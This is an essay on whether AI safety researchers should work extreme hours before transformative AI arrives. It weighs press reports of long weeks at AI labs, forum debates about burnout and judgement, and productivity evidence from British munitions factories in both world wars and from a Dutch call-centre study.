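# Should AI Safety Researchers Work Extreme Hours Before Transformative AI?

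## The question, and the hours AI researchers work now

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Researchers in AI companies, independent institutes, government bodies and universities test models for dangerous abilities, study what goes on inside them, and look for ways to keep them under human control. Many of them think that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within a few years. If they are right, little time remains for their work to make a difference, and an hour of research this year may be worth more than an hour ten years from now. Some have concluded that they should work as much as they physically can. Others think that if researchers do this, the field will lose good people just before it needs them.

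The question is whether safety researchers should move from a steady pace to extreme hours because transformative AI may be near. A steady pace, the baseline for comparison, is about 35 to 45 hours of work a week, kept up indefinitely. Extreme hours are 60 or more a week, kept up for months or longer. A sprint is a period of extreme hours with an end date that everyone knows in advance. AI companies use "sprint" more loosely for the weeks before a release, but a release can slip, so a researcher who works 70 hours a week "until we ship" is not sprinting by this definition.

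The deadline is the arrival of transformative AI, but nobody knows when that will be. Each person instead has timelines, the field's word for a probability distribution over the date of arrival. Someone with short timelines puts most of the probability on the next few years, while someone with long timelines spreads it over decades. Two researchers can agree on what a 70-hour week does to a person and still disagree about whether to work one, because they expect transformative AI to arrive at different times.

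It also matters who decides. A researcher who chooses her own hours knows her health, her savings and who depends on her at home. She acts on her own AI timelines, and can usually cut her hours the following week if they turn out to be too much. If she chooses badly, most of the harm falls on her, though some falls on colleagues who rely on her work.

A leader who asks a team for long hours knows much less. Her staff depend on her for pay and references, so when they agree, she cannot easily tell whether they are enthusiastic or afraid of looking uncommitted. She sees this month's results before she sees the exhaustion. She is also acting on her own AI timelines, which her staff may not share. Because the whole team starts together, several people may wear out at the same time, which can hurt a project far more than one departure.

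A whole field can also come to treat long hours as normal without anyone deciding that it should. This happens when enough respected people work long hours that newcomers assume they must do the same to get in. The norm then affects who joins and who stays. For example, a parent of small children who could do excellent research at 40 hours a week may never apply to a field that expects 70. So it is consistent to think that a particular 26-year-old who expects transformative AI soon should work 65 hours a week, and that her institute should not ask anyone to do so.

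### Reported hours at AI companies

The most quoted figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported on 22 October 2025 that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week. Mint Mumbai also published the opening of the article, as *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (2025). The article cites people at Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Apple and OpenAI. Several top researchers compared their circumstances to war, and Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, said the aim was to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years".

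Many of these workers told the Journal that the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends. They also said repeatedly that they chose to work these hours, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said she did not want to leave good ideas unexplored in what she called "a competition against time". But she makes that choice in a workplace where, by her account, everyone works all the time and there is no natural stopping point.

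It is much less clear how many people work like this. Axios' *Overwork is so back* describes the overwork as apparently confined to a small set of AI experts in very high demand, some of whom earn seven figures. The figure of 80 to 100 hours therefore applies to the top of a few companies and shouldn't be read as the average week of a lab employee. For a wider group, WIRED reported in mid-2025, shortly before OpenAI gave its staff a week off, that employees there often worked up to 80 hours a week, according to Futurism, but that is a maximum and doesn't show how long a typical week was.

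In August 2026, the BBC added newer accounts from current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described weeks-long sprints of more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). Ninety hours a week is almost 13 hours a day with no days off. One former technical employee of OpenAI reported working at least 70 hours in most weeks before leaving in 2025, and now works 50 to 60 hours at another AI startup, with more during sprints. The 70-hour figure is perhaps the most useful in the BBC's reporting because it describes ordinary weeks rather than the worst ones, but it is one anonymous person's recollection. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC's requests for comment.

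None of those accounts includes an instruction to work a given number of hours. Sergey Brin, the co-founder of Google, came close to one in a February 2025 memo to the staff who build Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The memo called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity" (Ma, 2025, *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*). Brin justified this by citing a "final race" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Ma explains as AI at least as smart as humans. He complained that some people worked less than 60 hours and that a small group did the bare minimum, which he called demoralising for everyone else. The New York Times, which first reported the memo, said it did not change Google's official attendance policy.

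Brin also warned that working more than 60 hours a week could lead to burnout, which is exhaustion, detachment from the work and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic stress at work. His optimum of 60 hours is at the very bottom of the extreme range, and the weeks that the Journal and the BBC describe are well into the range he warned against. The memo's sentence about 60 hours begins "In my experience", according to AIwire's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks in AGI Race* (2025). Brin has plenty of experience building a technology company, but the published parts of the memo include no measurement of output at 60 hours or at any other number.

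Startups commonly call a 72-hour week "996", meaning 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. The schedule became popular at Chinese technology companies. China's Supreme People's Court and its labour ministry jointly declared it illegal in 2021 (Fortune, 2025). The ruling came after several workers' deaths linked to the 12-hour day, according to Axios. American founders have since taken up the term with some pride. In August 2025, Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter on the software industry, described weeks of 80 hours or more as becoming the norm across AI startups (Orosz, 2025, *The Pulse #142*). One startup, Sonatic, advertised a job with on-site work seven days a week and free housing.

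US federal law does not limit weekly hours for anyone aged 16 or over, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* points out. The European Union limits the work week to an average of 48 hours including overtime, according to Realtid's *AI skulle ge mer fritid*, a Swedish report on the BBC's findings. A leader in Berlin or Paris who wants a team to work 60-hour weeks for months therefore has to settle whether that is legal before considering whether it is productive.

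### How far to trust these numbers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from what people told reporters. Nobody in these accounts kept a log that an outsider could check, and reporters writing about overwork tend to find people who overwork. The only measured evidence is indirect. Ramp, a corporate card company, recorded a jump in weekend takeaway orders in San Francisco during 2025, which Axios cites as a sign that more people come to the office on Saturdays. The orders don't show how long people stayed or what they got done.

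Nathan Lambert, who trains the Olmo family of open language models, writes in Interconnects' *Burning out* that plenty of the talk about 996 and "002" (midnight to midnight with a two-hour break) is performance for social media, but he adds that enough of it is real to affect him and his friends. In a comment on the essay, a doctoral student describes spending a Saturday on techniques for an industry internship while papers for the doctorate pile up. Nobody is forcing the student to do this, but the student feels that the only alternative is to be left out of every interesting project.

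"Hours worked" can also mean either hours at the office or hours of actual work, and the two differ a lot. For example, Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, a discussion site where much writing on AI safety appears, reported in 2021 that he spent about 70 hours a week in the office. He had tracked his time to the minute for several years, and about 40 of those hours were what he called "real work", or close to 60 if he counted meetings and work conversations. His week would count as a steady pace rather than extreme hours if only the real work were measured. Comparing 40 hours with 70 is meaningful only if both figures measure the same thing, and press reports almost never state which measure they use.

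### Hours in safety work

Most of the people in these reports build AI systems or products, and safety staff may work quite differently. Batson is a partial exception because many people count his field, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), as safety research. No organisation appears to have published a survey of working hours at AI safety organisations, so any claim that safety researchers typically work 80 hours a week, or 40, is a guess.

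The nearest substitute is the thread in which Habryka gave his figures, *How much do you (actually) work?* (Siebe, 2021). It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can, many of whom care about AI safety. Buck Shlegeris, who was then doing and managing technical research, estimated that he worked about 47 hours a week. In his previous job, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, he typically worked about 37. For roughly a third of 2019, when he had problems with fatigue, he worked closer to 20. He attributed the later rise partly to seniority and partly to doing more management, which tired him less than technical work did.

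Other people in the thread, not all of them in AI safety, reported fewer hours. One remote researcher tracked 25 to 35 hours a week and reckoned that each was worth an hour and a half at an office, so 40 tracked hours would equal 60 office hours. This person wrote that in a week of 35 to 40 tracked hours "something has gone wrong", and that a crash to about 20 often followed. The average over those two weeks is at most about 30 hours, which is within the person's usual range. If many researchers are like this one, some of the extra hours in a hard week are offset by fewer hours the week after.

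The thread is weak evidence for anything more than that, because it is five years old and its participants volunteered their own numbers. One of them suspected that people who worked less would stay silent, and another that people who worked more would understate their hours to avoid seeming to brag. Both said they would give more weight to an anonymous survey. A year and a half later, Rockwell (2022) asked the same forum again in *How many hours is your standard workweek?* and remarked that disclosing one's hours can cause shame or feel like a competition. Still, the people in the 2021 thread who measured their hours carefully mostly found fewer hours of real work than a standard contract assumes, which is a reason to be suspicious of a reported 90 hours.

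### What the decision depends on

How long researchers should work depends first on what the extra hours produce. The output multiplier, m, is a researcher's weekly output at extreme hours divided by her weekly output at a steady pace. If she produces 50% more in 60 hours than in 40, m is 1.5. If she spends the extra 20 hours making and fixing mistakes, m is 1, and it can fall lower. Lambert's experience gives some reason to worry. As he gets closer to burnout, his writing gets worse and he becomes less able to spot technical dead ends, which can waste months of research if missed.

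The risk of burnout has two parts. The first is the burnout rate, the yearly rate at which working researchers burn out, written λs at extreme hours and λ0 at a steady pace. Some people burn out at 40 hours a week too, so only the difference between the two rates counts against the longer hours. The second is the recovery time, R, the average time before a burned-out researcher is back at normal output. The recovery time is infinite for someone who leaves for good.

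How much the work lost to burnout matters depends on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a researcher works extreme hours for a year with m at 1.25, gaining three months of normal output, then burns out and produces nothing for six months. After eighteen months, she is three months behind where a steady pace would have put her. But if transformative AI arrives at the end of the first year, she is three months ahead at that point, and her burnout, however bad for her, doesn't reduce the work she did before it arrived.

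## The arguments for and against extreme hours

One argument for extreme hours is that a researcher who burns out after transformative AI arrives has already done the work that counted. Buck Shlegeris took this reasoning much further in a 2022 reply to Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. Salamon had written in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022) that she saw burnout among people working on AI risk more often than she thought was best for reducing that risk. Shlegeris asked how often would be best, and suggested that the answer might be quite often. His reply is perhaps still the most direct case for extreme hours that a safety researcher has put in writing.

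### The case for trying 60 hours

Shlegeris argued that some people are good enough for a safety organisation to hire if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Someone who takes such a job might keep up the pace, giving the field a researcher it would otherwise have turned away, or might burn out and give up on the field for good. He thought that trying could still have the highest expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by their likelihood), especially if one person's work will be worth much less in future because many more people will be doing it. If enough people are in this position, a healthy field would have a lot of burnout. He said he was not confident of any of this.

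Whether a researcher should take a job with extreme hours can depend on how much her later work is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that the job requires 60 hours a week, and she has an even chance of keeping that up for five years or burning out and leaving after one. On average, she would contribute three years of work. Suppose she could instead do other safety work at 35 hours a week for all five years, with each year worth 70% as much as a year in the job. That adds up to 3.5 years, so she should turn the job down. But if each year's work is worth half as much as the year before, the job comes to about 1.47 on average and the alternative to about 1.36, counting her first year in the job as 1. She should then take the job, because the later years she risks losing are worth much less.

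This argument doesn't apply to researchers whom organisations would hire at 40 hours. Shlegeris compares 60 hours with 35, the bottom of the steady range. Sixty is 71% more than 35 but only a third more than 45, and someone who could get hired working 45 hours has no need to risk working 60. He also doesn't count what the employer puts into training at the start. If a researcher leaves after a year, her manager has spent months of attention on her that could have gone to someone who stayed.

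The gamble also assumes that she does something useful before she burns out. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes a resident at a summer programme called Generator who arrived well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field. The resident burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional path. This is only one case, but a newcomer who lasts a few months has probably taken more from the field in other people's time than they gave back.

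Arjun Panickssery made a broader case in *Consider working more hours and taking more stimulants* (2022), addressed to people who had never thought of trying 60 hours a week instead of 30 or 40. He argued that the most productive week may be a long one, since top performers in business routinely work long hours. He expected long hours early in a career to speed up learning, because a person gets through more projects and tries more ways of doing them. The gains can compound even if short-term output doesn't rise. He also thought people may worry too much about burnout if most of their impact comes from a small chance of becoming exceptional.

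Commenters objected most to the last point, because lists of successful people's habits leave out everyone who had the same habits and burned out. Panickssery had already answered in the essay that this matters less to someone who only cares about exceptional outcomes. But that person still needs to know how likely long hours are to make them exceptional and how likely they are to burn them out, and he estimated neither. One commenter replied to the point about learning that long hours help people gather experience faster, while shorter hours or a holiday may help them learn from the experience they already have. That seems right for anyone whose last three projects failed for reasons they haven't worked out.

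More recent defences are more modest. In a LessWrong thread about whether people worried about AI should ease off, one commenter, who works about 60 hours a week, called 70 hours a week with two to four weeks of holiday a year a reasonable default for someone who feels good on it. When others objected that people perform better with more rest, the commenter replied that the improvement also has to outweigh the work lost while resting. This is correct, and people who recommend rest often skip this comparison. But the commenter would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that a culture of working more than 60 hours a week makes an organisation less productive unless it takes special care to hire people suited to those hours.

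Another participant in the thread works 50 to 70 hours a week, depending on the project. The deadline isn't the reason, since this person would work about as hard if transformative AI were five years closer or fifteen years further away. A third participant would push past normal limits if it were one year away, but thinks doing so now is a bad idea.

In *Hiking an analogy for sustainable work*, a manager takes a similar view and wants people to work the hours at which they can sustainably do their best work, whether that is 60 or 40. These defences all concern either people who can thrive on long hours or a deadline that is very close. None of these writers repeats Shlegeris's suggestion that the field might do best with a high level of burnout.

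### Salamon's two principles

Salamon's essay is about people who put parts of their normal lives on hold because they consider AI risk an emergency. She proposes two principles for deciding when that makes sense.

Whether extreme hours make sense depends partly on how long the emergency lasts. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, meals, exercise or time with friends, which Salamon compares to borrowing from the future. Someone with five hours to deal with a problem may do well to skip sleep, but someone with a year should go to bed at the usual time. People can neglect some things, such as housework, for longer than they can go without sleep, but in a long emergency most of life should look close to normal.

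Her second principle is that it matters how well people know what to do. For example, a person who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what she needs, so it may be worth her working very long hours at a job that leaves her too tired to think. But someone who doesn't know what would solve her problem should protect her general abilities, such as her health, her curiosity and her range of skills, because she can't tell which of them she will need. Salamon applies this even to short emergencies.

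By this standard, she thought AI risk called for a mostly normal life. She wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or more than thirty years later, but her conclusion depended more on her belief that nobody had a good map of how to make AI safe. She suspected that some people who were burning themselves out on a particular plan might contribute at least as much within five years by building up their general abilities instead.

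She supported some kinds of hard work. She favoured doing the obvious experiments where people could do them without wearing themselves out, and liked to see people push their limits on work that excited them. She also noticed that an emergency can prompt people to drop pointless obligations, face conflicts they had avoided and attempt more original research. She suggested telling this apart from borrowing by checking whether a person's abilities are growing or shrinking. Someone who lives on stimulants and has no time to exercise or read a textbook is borrowing.

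### Her reply to Shlegeris

Salamon began her reply by conceding that people working 60 obsessive hours a week would probably produce more than the same people at 35 if only one engineering project could affect AI safety and a person's contribution to it mattered for only a year or two. Later in the reply she extended that period to perhaps five years. Her disagreement with Shlegeris is therefore about whether those conditions hold.

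She gave several reasons for thinking that they don't. She did not expect AI to transform the world within two years. She thought the field was growing, but not so fast that a researcher would soon stop mattering, and admitted that in 2009 she had wrongly expected this to happen in her own career. A young researcher who stays healthy and keeps learning can also expect to be more productive in two years than now, which could cancel out the effect of a larger field. Shlegeris's organisation, Redwood Research, would want veterans who already knew how it worked.

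Salamon also questioned how much a person contributes by clearing the hiring bar, since no single project accounted for most of what mattered and the existing projects were partly short of managers' time. Someone who just clears the bar therefore adds only the difference between her work and the next candidate's. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, the new hire adds all her work but takes time her manager might have used better. She also gives up whatever she might have noticed or started elsewhere. This seems the most damaging reply to Shlegeris, because it applies even if she is unlikely to burn out.

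Salamon's last reason was that people in the field were still confused about what would help, so it needed researchers who would notice when a plan didn't make sense and be willing to backtrack, even if they lost face. She expected more of this from people who average 35 hours a week than from people who average 60, not counting brief sprints. But she thought the work would also suffer if people kept to 35 hours only by shutting out how much it matters.

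Shlegeris thanked her, said he agreed with a bunch of it, and said he might explain later where they differed. Another commenter gave him more practical advice. They thought it unwise to take a 60-hour job to see whether one burns out, and recommended trying many jobs on different teams, noticing which parts of each are energising or draining, and learning to get more done per hour. These are better tests because failing one doesn't end a career. But someone who expects transformative AI in eighteen months doesn't have time to try five teams first.

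### Well-understood and exploratory work

Salamon's concession and her last reason are about different kinds of work. In well-understood work, people know what to do and can tell when they have done it. Examples are running an established set of tests on a new model, fixing an experiment's software, and repeating a known experiment on more models. In exploratory work, choosing the question is much of the job, and a researcher may not learn for months whether she chose well. An example is working out what evidence would show that a model isn't hiding its goals.

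An extra hour of well-understood work is usually worth something as long as the researcher doesn't make mistakes, but an hour of exploratory work may be worth nothing if she is exploring in the wrong direction. Panickssery himself thought the experiment with 60 hours might be less worthwhile for intellectual research than for operations or entrepreneurship. He quoted Paul Graham, a programmer and startup investor, who could do the harder kinds of writing or programming for about five hours a day but could work all the time when running a startup.

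A commenter on Salamon's essay argued that the quantity and quality of people's insights don't seem to depend much on how many hours they work. The commenter's extreme example was June Huh, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician known for short working days. One exceptional mathematician doesn't show what shorter hours would do for anyone else, and the commenter admitted that the argument only works if insight is what safety research lacks most.

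David Althaus gave a more useful account in reply to Panickssery. He had pushed himself to work more as a researcher, and burned out. He thought that his best ideas were perhaps a hundred times as important as his average one, and that people who mainly count hours are drawn to ideas that are easy to write up or carry out. Most of the core ideas for one of his articles came after he had cut his hours substantially. If he is right about how much ideas differ in value, even a slightly lower chance of having a very good one would outweigh the benefit of 20 extra hours. But he said he would be much more optimistic about long hours for someone young, healthy and robust who had very short timelines.

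These accounts all illustrate the value of slack, or time and energy not committed to any task. Slack leaves room to notice mistakes and change direction. Suppose a researcher has planned 60 hours of experiments this week, and one result looks slightly odd. Following it up would mean dropping work she has promised someone, so she writes it down and carries on. With ten free hours, she would have looked into it, and might have found that the whole series was measuring the wrong thing. A friend of one commenter worked at a startup while taking a stimulant every day, and realised only many months later that the company wasn't making progress. As Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects, working too hard also pushes AI researchers towards narrower and less creative approaches.

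Another commenter, however, found that when they work 60 or more hours a week, they think about nothing but the work for weeks. They keep working on it subconsciously while doing other things, which they compared to a mathematician finding a proof while swimming. This concentration can help with exploratory work, but the commenter also described it as having blinders on, so it probably helps most when the researcher has already chosen the right problem. Their best range was 50 to 68 hours a week, and they suspected that work people can do for more than 70 hours isn't mentally demanding.

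Slack isn't the same as short hours, either. A researcher who works 60 hours and keeps 10 of them free has more slack than one whose 40 hours are full of meetings and who goes home to a sick parent. If slack is what matters, a leader can protect some of it within a long week. Long hours are dangerous because most people who work them do so because they have too many tasks, so any free hour goes to the next task.

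*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that some exploratory work stays valuable even close to the deadline, because future AI researchers could continue an incomplete line of work and would then depend less on their own judgement about what to study. This only works if someone chooses good directions and describes them clearly enough for others to continue. If short timelines did make exploratory work pointless, since it can take years to pay off, safety researchers would be left with mostly well-understood work, which suits long hours.

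### Whether effort distorts judgement

Elias Schmied raised a different objection in June 2026, in *A simple argument for trying less hard*. By "trying hard" he means working very hard, pushing oneself to the brink and being intensely focused on a goal. His argument has four steps:

1. People who try to improve the long-term future are very unsure whether their work does good or harm.
2. They therefore have to watch their own reasoning closely, so that they don't do harm on balance.
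3. Trying hard distorts that reasoning. It makes people more inclined to justify what they are already doing, and leaves them less slack to question it.
4. All else being equal, they should therefore try less hard.

To support the first step, Schmied listed ways safety work might backfire. Bad regulation could make things worse. Concentrating control over AI could help authoritarians, while spreading it widely could help people who want to misuse it. Weak safety research could reassure the public without reducing the danger. Safety work can also speed up AI progress, and Schmied noted that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He was sceptical of several items on the list. He also quoted Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of AI safety work, who put the odds that his actions do good rather than harm at worse than 51 to 49.

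The size of Schmied's effect depends heavily on those odds. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that good and bad outcomes are equally large, and that a researcher's work has a 55% chance of doing good and a 45% chance of doing harm. The net value of each unit of work is then 10 points. If long hours let her do 25% more work but impair her judgement enough to lower the chance of doing good to 54%, the net value of each unit falls to 8 points, and the total is still 10 (1.25 × 8). If her chance of doing good started at 90%, it would have to fall to 82% to cancel the gain. So a person lobbying for a disputed law should worry about this effect more than a person testing whether a new model can help build a biological weapon.

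If the odds that a researcher's work helps are close to even, though, a steady 40 hours isn't worth much either. The argument then implies that she should first find out whether her work helps at all, not just work fewer hours. A week spent finding out could be worth more than a year of the work.

Schmied's third step has the least support. In a note to his sentence about effort distorting judgement, he called the effect well known in psychology but cited no study, and he added that Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, wrote the sentence. He also offered a more speculative reason from active inference, a theory of the brain that treats both beliefs and desires as expectations about the world. If that is right, wanting an outcome may distort what a person perceives before she starts to reason about it. A commenter objected that beliefs and desires are easy to tell apart, since beliefs concern what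 is already true and desires concern what isn't yet. But effort could distort judgement even if the theory is wrong, because someone who has given up her weekends and most of her friendships for a project has an obvious reason not to conclude that it was useless.

A researcher's reason to avoid an unwelcome answer comes from what she has invested, and hours are only part of that. Salamon noticed that people sometimes adopt an organisation's story about its strategy because they want to work there and be promoted, which can happen just as easily at 40 hours a week. Shorter hours would give such a person more time to think, but wouldn't remove her reason to avoid the answer.

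One commenter replied to Schmied that reflecting on one's course of action is also a form of trying hard, and proposed that people put less effort into rushing in a direction they have already chosen. Schmied agreed that his framing was poor, but said he had already doubted whether consciously trying to be objective is enough. For the same reason, another reader thought it wouldn't quite work to tell people to try hard and keep their judgement sound, since someone who has lost judgement would struggle to notice. The first commenter's advice is still more useful to a researcher because it specifies where to put in less effort. She could keep her total hours and use some of them to check whether the project is a good idea, ideally with someone who has no stake in it.

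Another commenter, Toby, argued that the group's judgement matters more than any one member's. In a court, the prosecution and the defence each argue for an assigned conclusion, and the better arguments are supposed to win. A field of biased enthusiasts might reach good conclusions in a similar way. Schmied replied that a company with wrong beliefs about its customers eventually goes out of business, while nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the long-term future. He also guessed that the most influential people in the field tend to be among those who work hardest, so their errors would spread. The court comparison is also poor because a court has a judge who works for neither side, and AI safety has few people in that position.

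Toby also pointed out that doing less isn't neutral, because if nobody can say whether a project helps or harms, the effect of abandoning it is also unknown. Schmied accepted that distortion is only one of many considerations, and did not claim to know how much anyone should reduce their effort.

### Which of the premises can be checked

Shlegeris's case rests mostly on quantities that people can estimate at least roughly: how much more a person produces at 60 hours, how likely she is to burn out, how useful she is before she does, and how quickly later work loses value. Schmied's case depends on the chance that a given project does harm, which is much harder to estimate. An organisation could study how long hours affect judgement by asking researchers to predict whether their projects will succeed, then comparing the accuracy of predictions made after a month of long hours with that of predictions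 made after a normal month.

Salamon's premises described the world in 2022, and some have changed in the four years since. She was right that transformative AI was more than two years away. She also thought it was probably more than five years away, which can't be checked until 2027. But a correct forecast in 2022 is no evidence that two or five years remain now, so anyone who uses her argument today needs a new forecast.

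Her premise about labour has changed the most. When she wrote that the supply was growing but not at a crazy rate, she was thinking of people. Now researchers also have to consider AI systems that do research. If these systems only add to the total labour, each researcher's work in 2028 will be a smaller part of it, and Shlegeris's case for working hardest early becomes stronger. If the systems instead multiply what each researcher can do, an hour of a researcher's time in 2028 could be worth several hours today, and researchers should make sure they can still work then.

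*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes the common view that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time" and that present work is marginal. The essay suggests that this view may only reflect a lack of ideas among the people who hold it, but grants that it has some logic. If the view is right, short timelines are a reason to rest now, because later hours will be worth more.

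The shortage of managers appears to have lasted. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives too little status to people who start and build organisations, and that this slows its growth. Its author runs a safety organisation and acknowledges the conflict of interest. If there are still too few people to lead projects, a junior researcher who works 60 hours a week may just finish her tasks sooner and wait longer for review, while an extra hour from an experienced manager could let several others continue their work.

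Salamon's most important premise was that nobody had a good map, which is now much truer of some safety work than of the rest. Tests for dangerous abilities have become routine enough that a team can plan them, divide them up and know when it has finished. Salamon concedes that long hours for a limited time can make sense if the results matter soon, and that applies to these tests. But people still disagree about whether whole research programmes help or harm, as Schmied's list shows, and Salamon's warning still applies to those programmes, even for someone who expects transformative AI next year.

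## How much extra research long hours produce

Anna Salamon and Buck Shlegeris didn't settle how much more people get done at 60 hours a week than at 35, even on a clear engineering project. A researcher who goes from 45 hours a week to 70 works 56% more hours, but she gets 56% more done only if the extra hours are as productive as the first 45.

Whether they are depends on her marginal output, which is what one more hour adds to the week's total. This is easily confused with her average output, which is the total divided by the hours worked. Suppose she produces one unit of work an hour for the first 45 hours, half a unit an hour for the next 15, and nothing in the last 10. Her total rises from 45 units to 52.5, so the output multiplier m is about 1.17. Her average over the 70 hours is still 0.75 units an hour, even though the last 10 hours add nothing.

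Working late can also make later hours less productive. If a researcher works until midnight on Tuesday and is slow on Wednesday, the work she loses on Wednesday has to be subtracted from what she gained on Tuesday night. She can therefore do good work in a late hour and still finish the week with less done than if she had gone home, and she won't notice this if she looks only at that hour's work.

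Working 70 hours a week instead of 45 multiplies a researcher's output by m = 1 + 0.56q, where q is what an extra hour adds, on average, relative to an ordinary hour. If the extra hours are as productive as the rest, q is 1 and m is 1.56. If they are half as productive, m is 1.28. If they add nothing, m is 1, and if they reduce total output, m is below 1.

### Where output stops rising

The best measurements of output at very long hours come from British munitions factories in the First World War. *The Productivity of Working Hours*, by the economist John Pencavel (2014), reanalysed records that government investigators had collected. Its main dataset has 122 weekly observations from 1916, covering four groups of workers at a large factory in the Midlands: about 100 women, another 40 women, 56 men and 15 youths. Their average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week, partly because the army's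 demand for shells rose and fell.

These records suit the question unusually well. Most of the workers were paid by the piece, so the factory counted what they made. A wartime law banned the informal limits on output that workers had used to protect their piece rates. The investigators subtracted meals, absences and setting-up time, so 70 recorded hours means 70 hours of actual work. By that measure, Oliver Habryka's 70 hours in the office would count as between 40 and 60.

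Pencavel found that below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49, each further hour added less than the one before. Output peaked at about 63 hours, and at 70 hours it was about the same as at 56.

His estimates are detailed enough to calculate m. Below 49 hours a week, each extra hour adds 126 units to his output index. Weekly output at 49 hours is roughly 6,360 units, based on the group averages he reports. Above 49 hours, weekly output equals that level plus 126x − 4.53x², where x is the number of hours past 49. The table gives the results, with every column set to 100 at 45 hours.

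| Hours a week | Time worked | Total output | Output per hour | What one more hour adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 49 | 109 | 109 | 100 | 100 |
| 56 | 124 | 120 | 96 | 50 |
| 60 | 133 | 123 | 92 | 21 |
| 63 | 140 | 124 | 88 | about 0 |
| 70 | 156 | 120 | 77 | −51 |

For 70 hours against 45, m is therefore about 1.2. The 25 extra hours produced about as much as nine ordinary ones. Output was slightly higher at 60 hours than at 70. The fall after 63 hours is less certain than the flattening before it, because few of the observed weeks were that long. Pencavel concludes more cautiously that above 60 hours, output doesn't depend much on hours.

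Part of the loss came from working on Sundays. At the same total hours, weeks without a day off produced about 10% less. When Pencavel separated this from the effect of the hours themselves, the peak moved from 63 hours to 68. He also writes that 48 hours over six days produced 1.4% more than 70 hours over seven. However, his printed coefficients imply that the 70-hour week produced about 10% more, so this comparison is weak evidence. Even 10% is a small gain for 22 extra hours. On the same coefficients, 66 hours over six days would produce about a third more than 45, so someone set on a long week should probably keep a day off.

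Another set of records in the paper, covering 43 women who cut rough shell forgings to length, is more favorable to long hours. One investigator described this work as generally considered the hardest operation in shell-making. The women had one day off a week, and their output rose almost in proportion to their hours, up to the longest week of 63 hours. Estimated output was about 29% higher at 60 hours than at 45. But more than half of the women worked 45 hours or less, where Pencavel would expect output to be proportional anyway. The comparison is also between different women, and the strongest may have worked the longest.

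His figures may also make long hours look more productive than they were, because they cover only people who were at work. They leave out anyone whom the long weeks had made too ill to come in, so they miss the work lost to those absences.

More recent evidence comes from *Working Hours and Productivity* (Collewet and Sauermann, 2017), which followed 332 call-centre agents at a Dutch mobile phone company over 33,123 agent-days. These agents worked much shorter weeks, and a planning department set their schedules from forecasts of customer demand. If the agents had chosen their own hours, they might have stayed late on days when they felt sharp, which would make long days look more productive than they are.

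When an agent's hours rose by 1%, calls answered rose by 0.9%. If that rate held from 45 to 70 hours a week, m would be about 1.49. But these agents averaged only 17.7 hours a week on calls, so the result is weak evidence about what happens after 60. It does show that people can begin to slow down within a part-time week. Call quality improved slightly on longer days, as fewer customers had to call back, perhaps because slower agents were more careful.

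Collewet and Sauermann found no sign that a long day slowed agents down on the following days. But they note that *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) found that long weeks lowered the munitions workers' output in the weeks that followed. If so, an m of 1.2 calculated from single weeks is too high for someone who works 70 hours every week for half a year.

The effect of longer hours varies across other workplaces. In Collewet and Sauermann's review of earlier studies, citrus pickers' output rose in proportion to their hours, while paramedics on long shifts showed diminishing returns. Most of the studies found diminishing returns, so it is fairly clear that extra hours tend to be less productive, though how much less depends on the job.

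### An emergency sprint in 1940

In the spring of 1940, Germany overran France, and the British army escaped from Dunkirk without most of its equipment. British factories began working much longer hours. On 22 May, the Minister of Supply instructed people on urgent contracts to work full time, seven days a week, according to The Spectator's *Hours of Work in War-Time*.

Output rose quickly at first. By 6 June, a tank factory in the Midlands had everyone over 16 working twelve hours every day, or 84 hours a week, and had increased production by 20%, according to the wire report *Munitions Drive*. The report doesn't include the earlier hours, so the 20% increase isn't enough to calculate m.

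*British War Factories* (1941), in the Otago Daily Times, reported a parliamentary committee's later finding that hours of up to 72 a week had brought a "remarkable increase in output". After a few weeks, output dropped and the hours became shorter. Government investigators who visited three ordnance factories that summer saw definite signs of fatigue, according to Inman's *Labour in the Munitions Industries* (1957), part of the official history of the war. Many workers were taking days off that the schedule didn't allow, and some had organised a rota among themselves.

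By July, the government was trying to undo its order. Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, warned firms in notes that each person's productive capacity would fall rapidly if they kept up a seven-day week of 70 hours or more, according to *Contrast in War Work*. He proposed a limit of 60 hours. Late that month, Herbert Morrison announced that ordnance factories would drop the seven-day week, as the Auckland Star's *Epic Effort* (1940) reported. The episode had lasted about two months.

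The Spectator's *Output and Hours* had predicted this. It warned that Sunday work could backfire within a few weeks, and that 63 hours over six days would yield about as much as a seven-day week. It drew on the First World War inquiries that Pencavel later reanalysed, so the government already had good evidence when it gave the order. The order may still have been right if tanks were worth more in June than in August.

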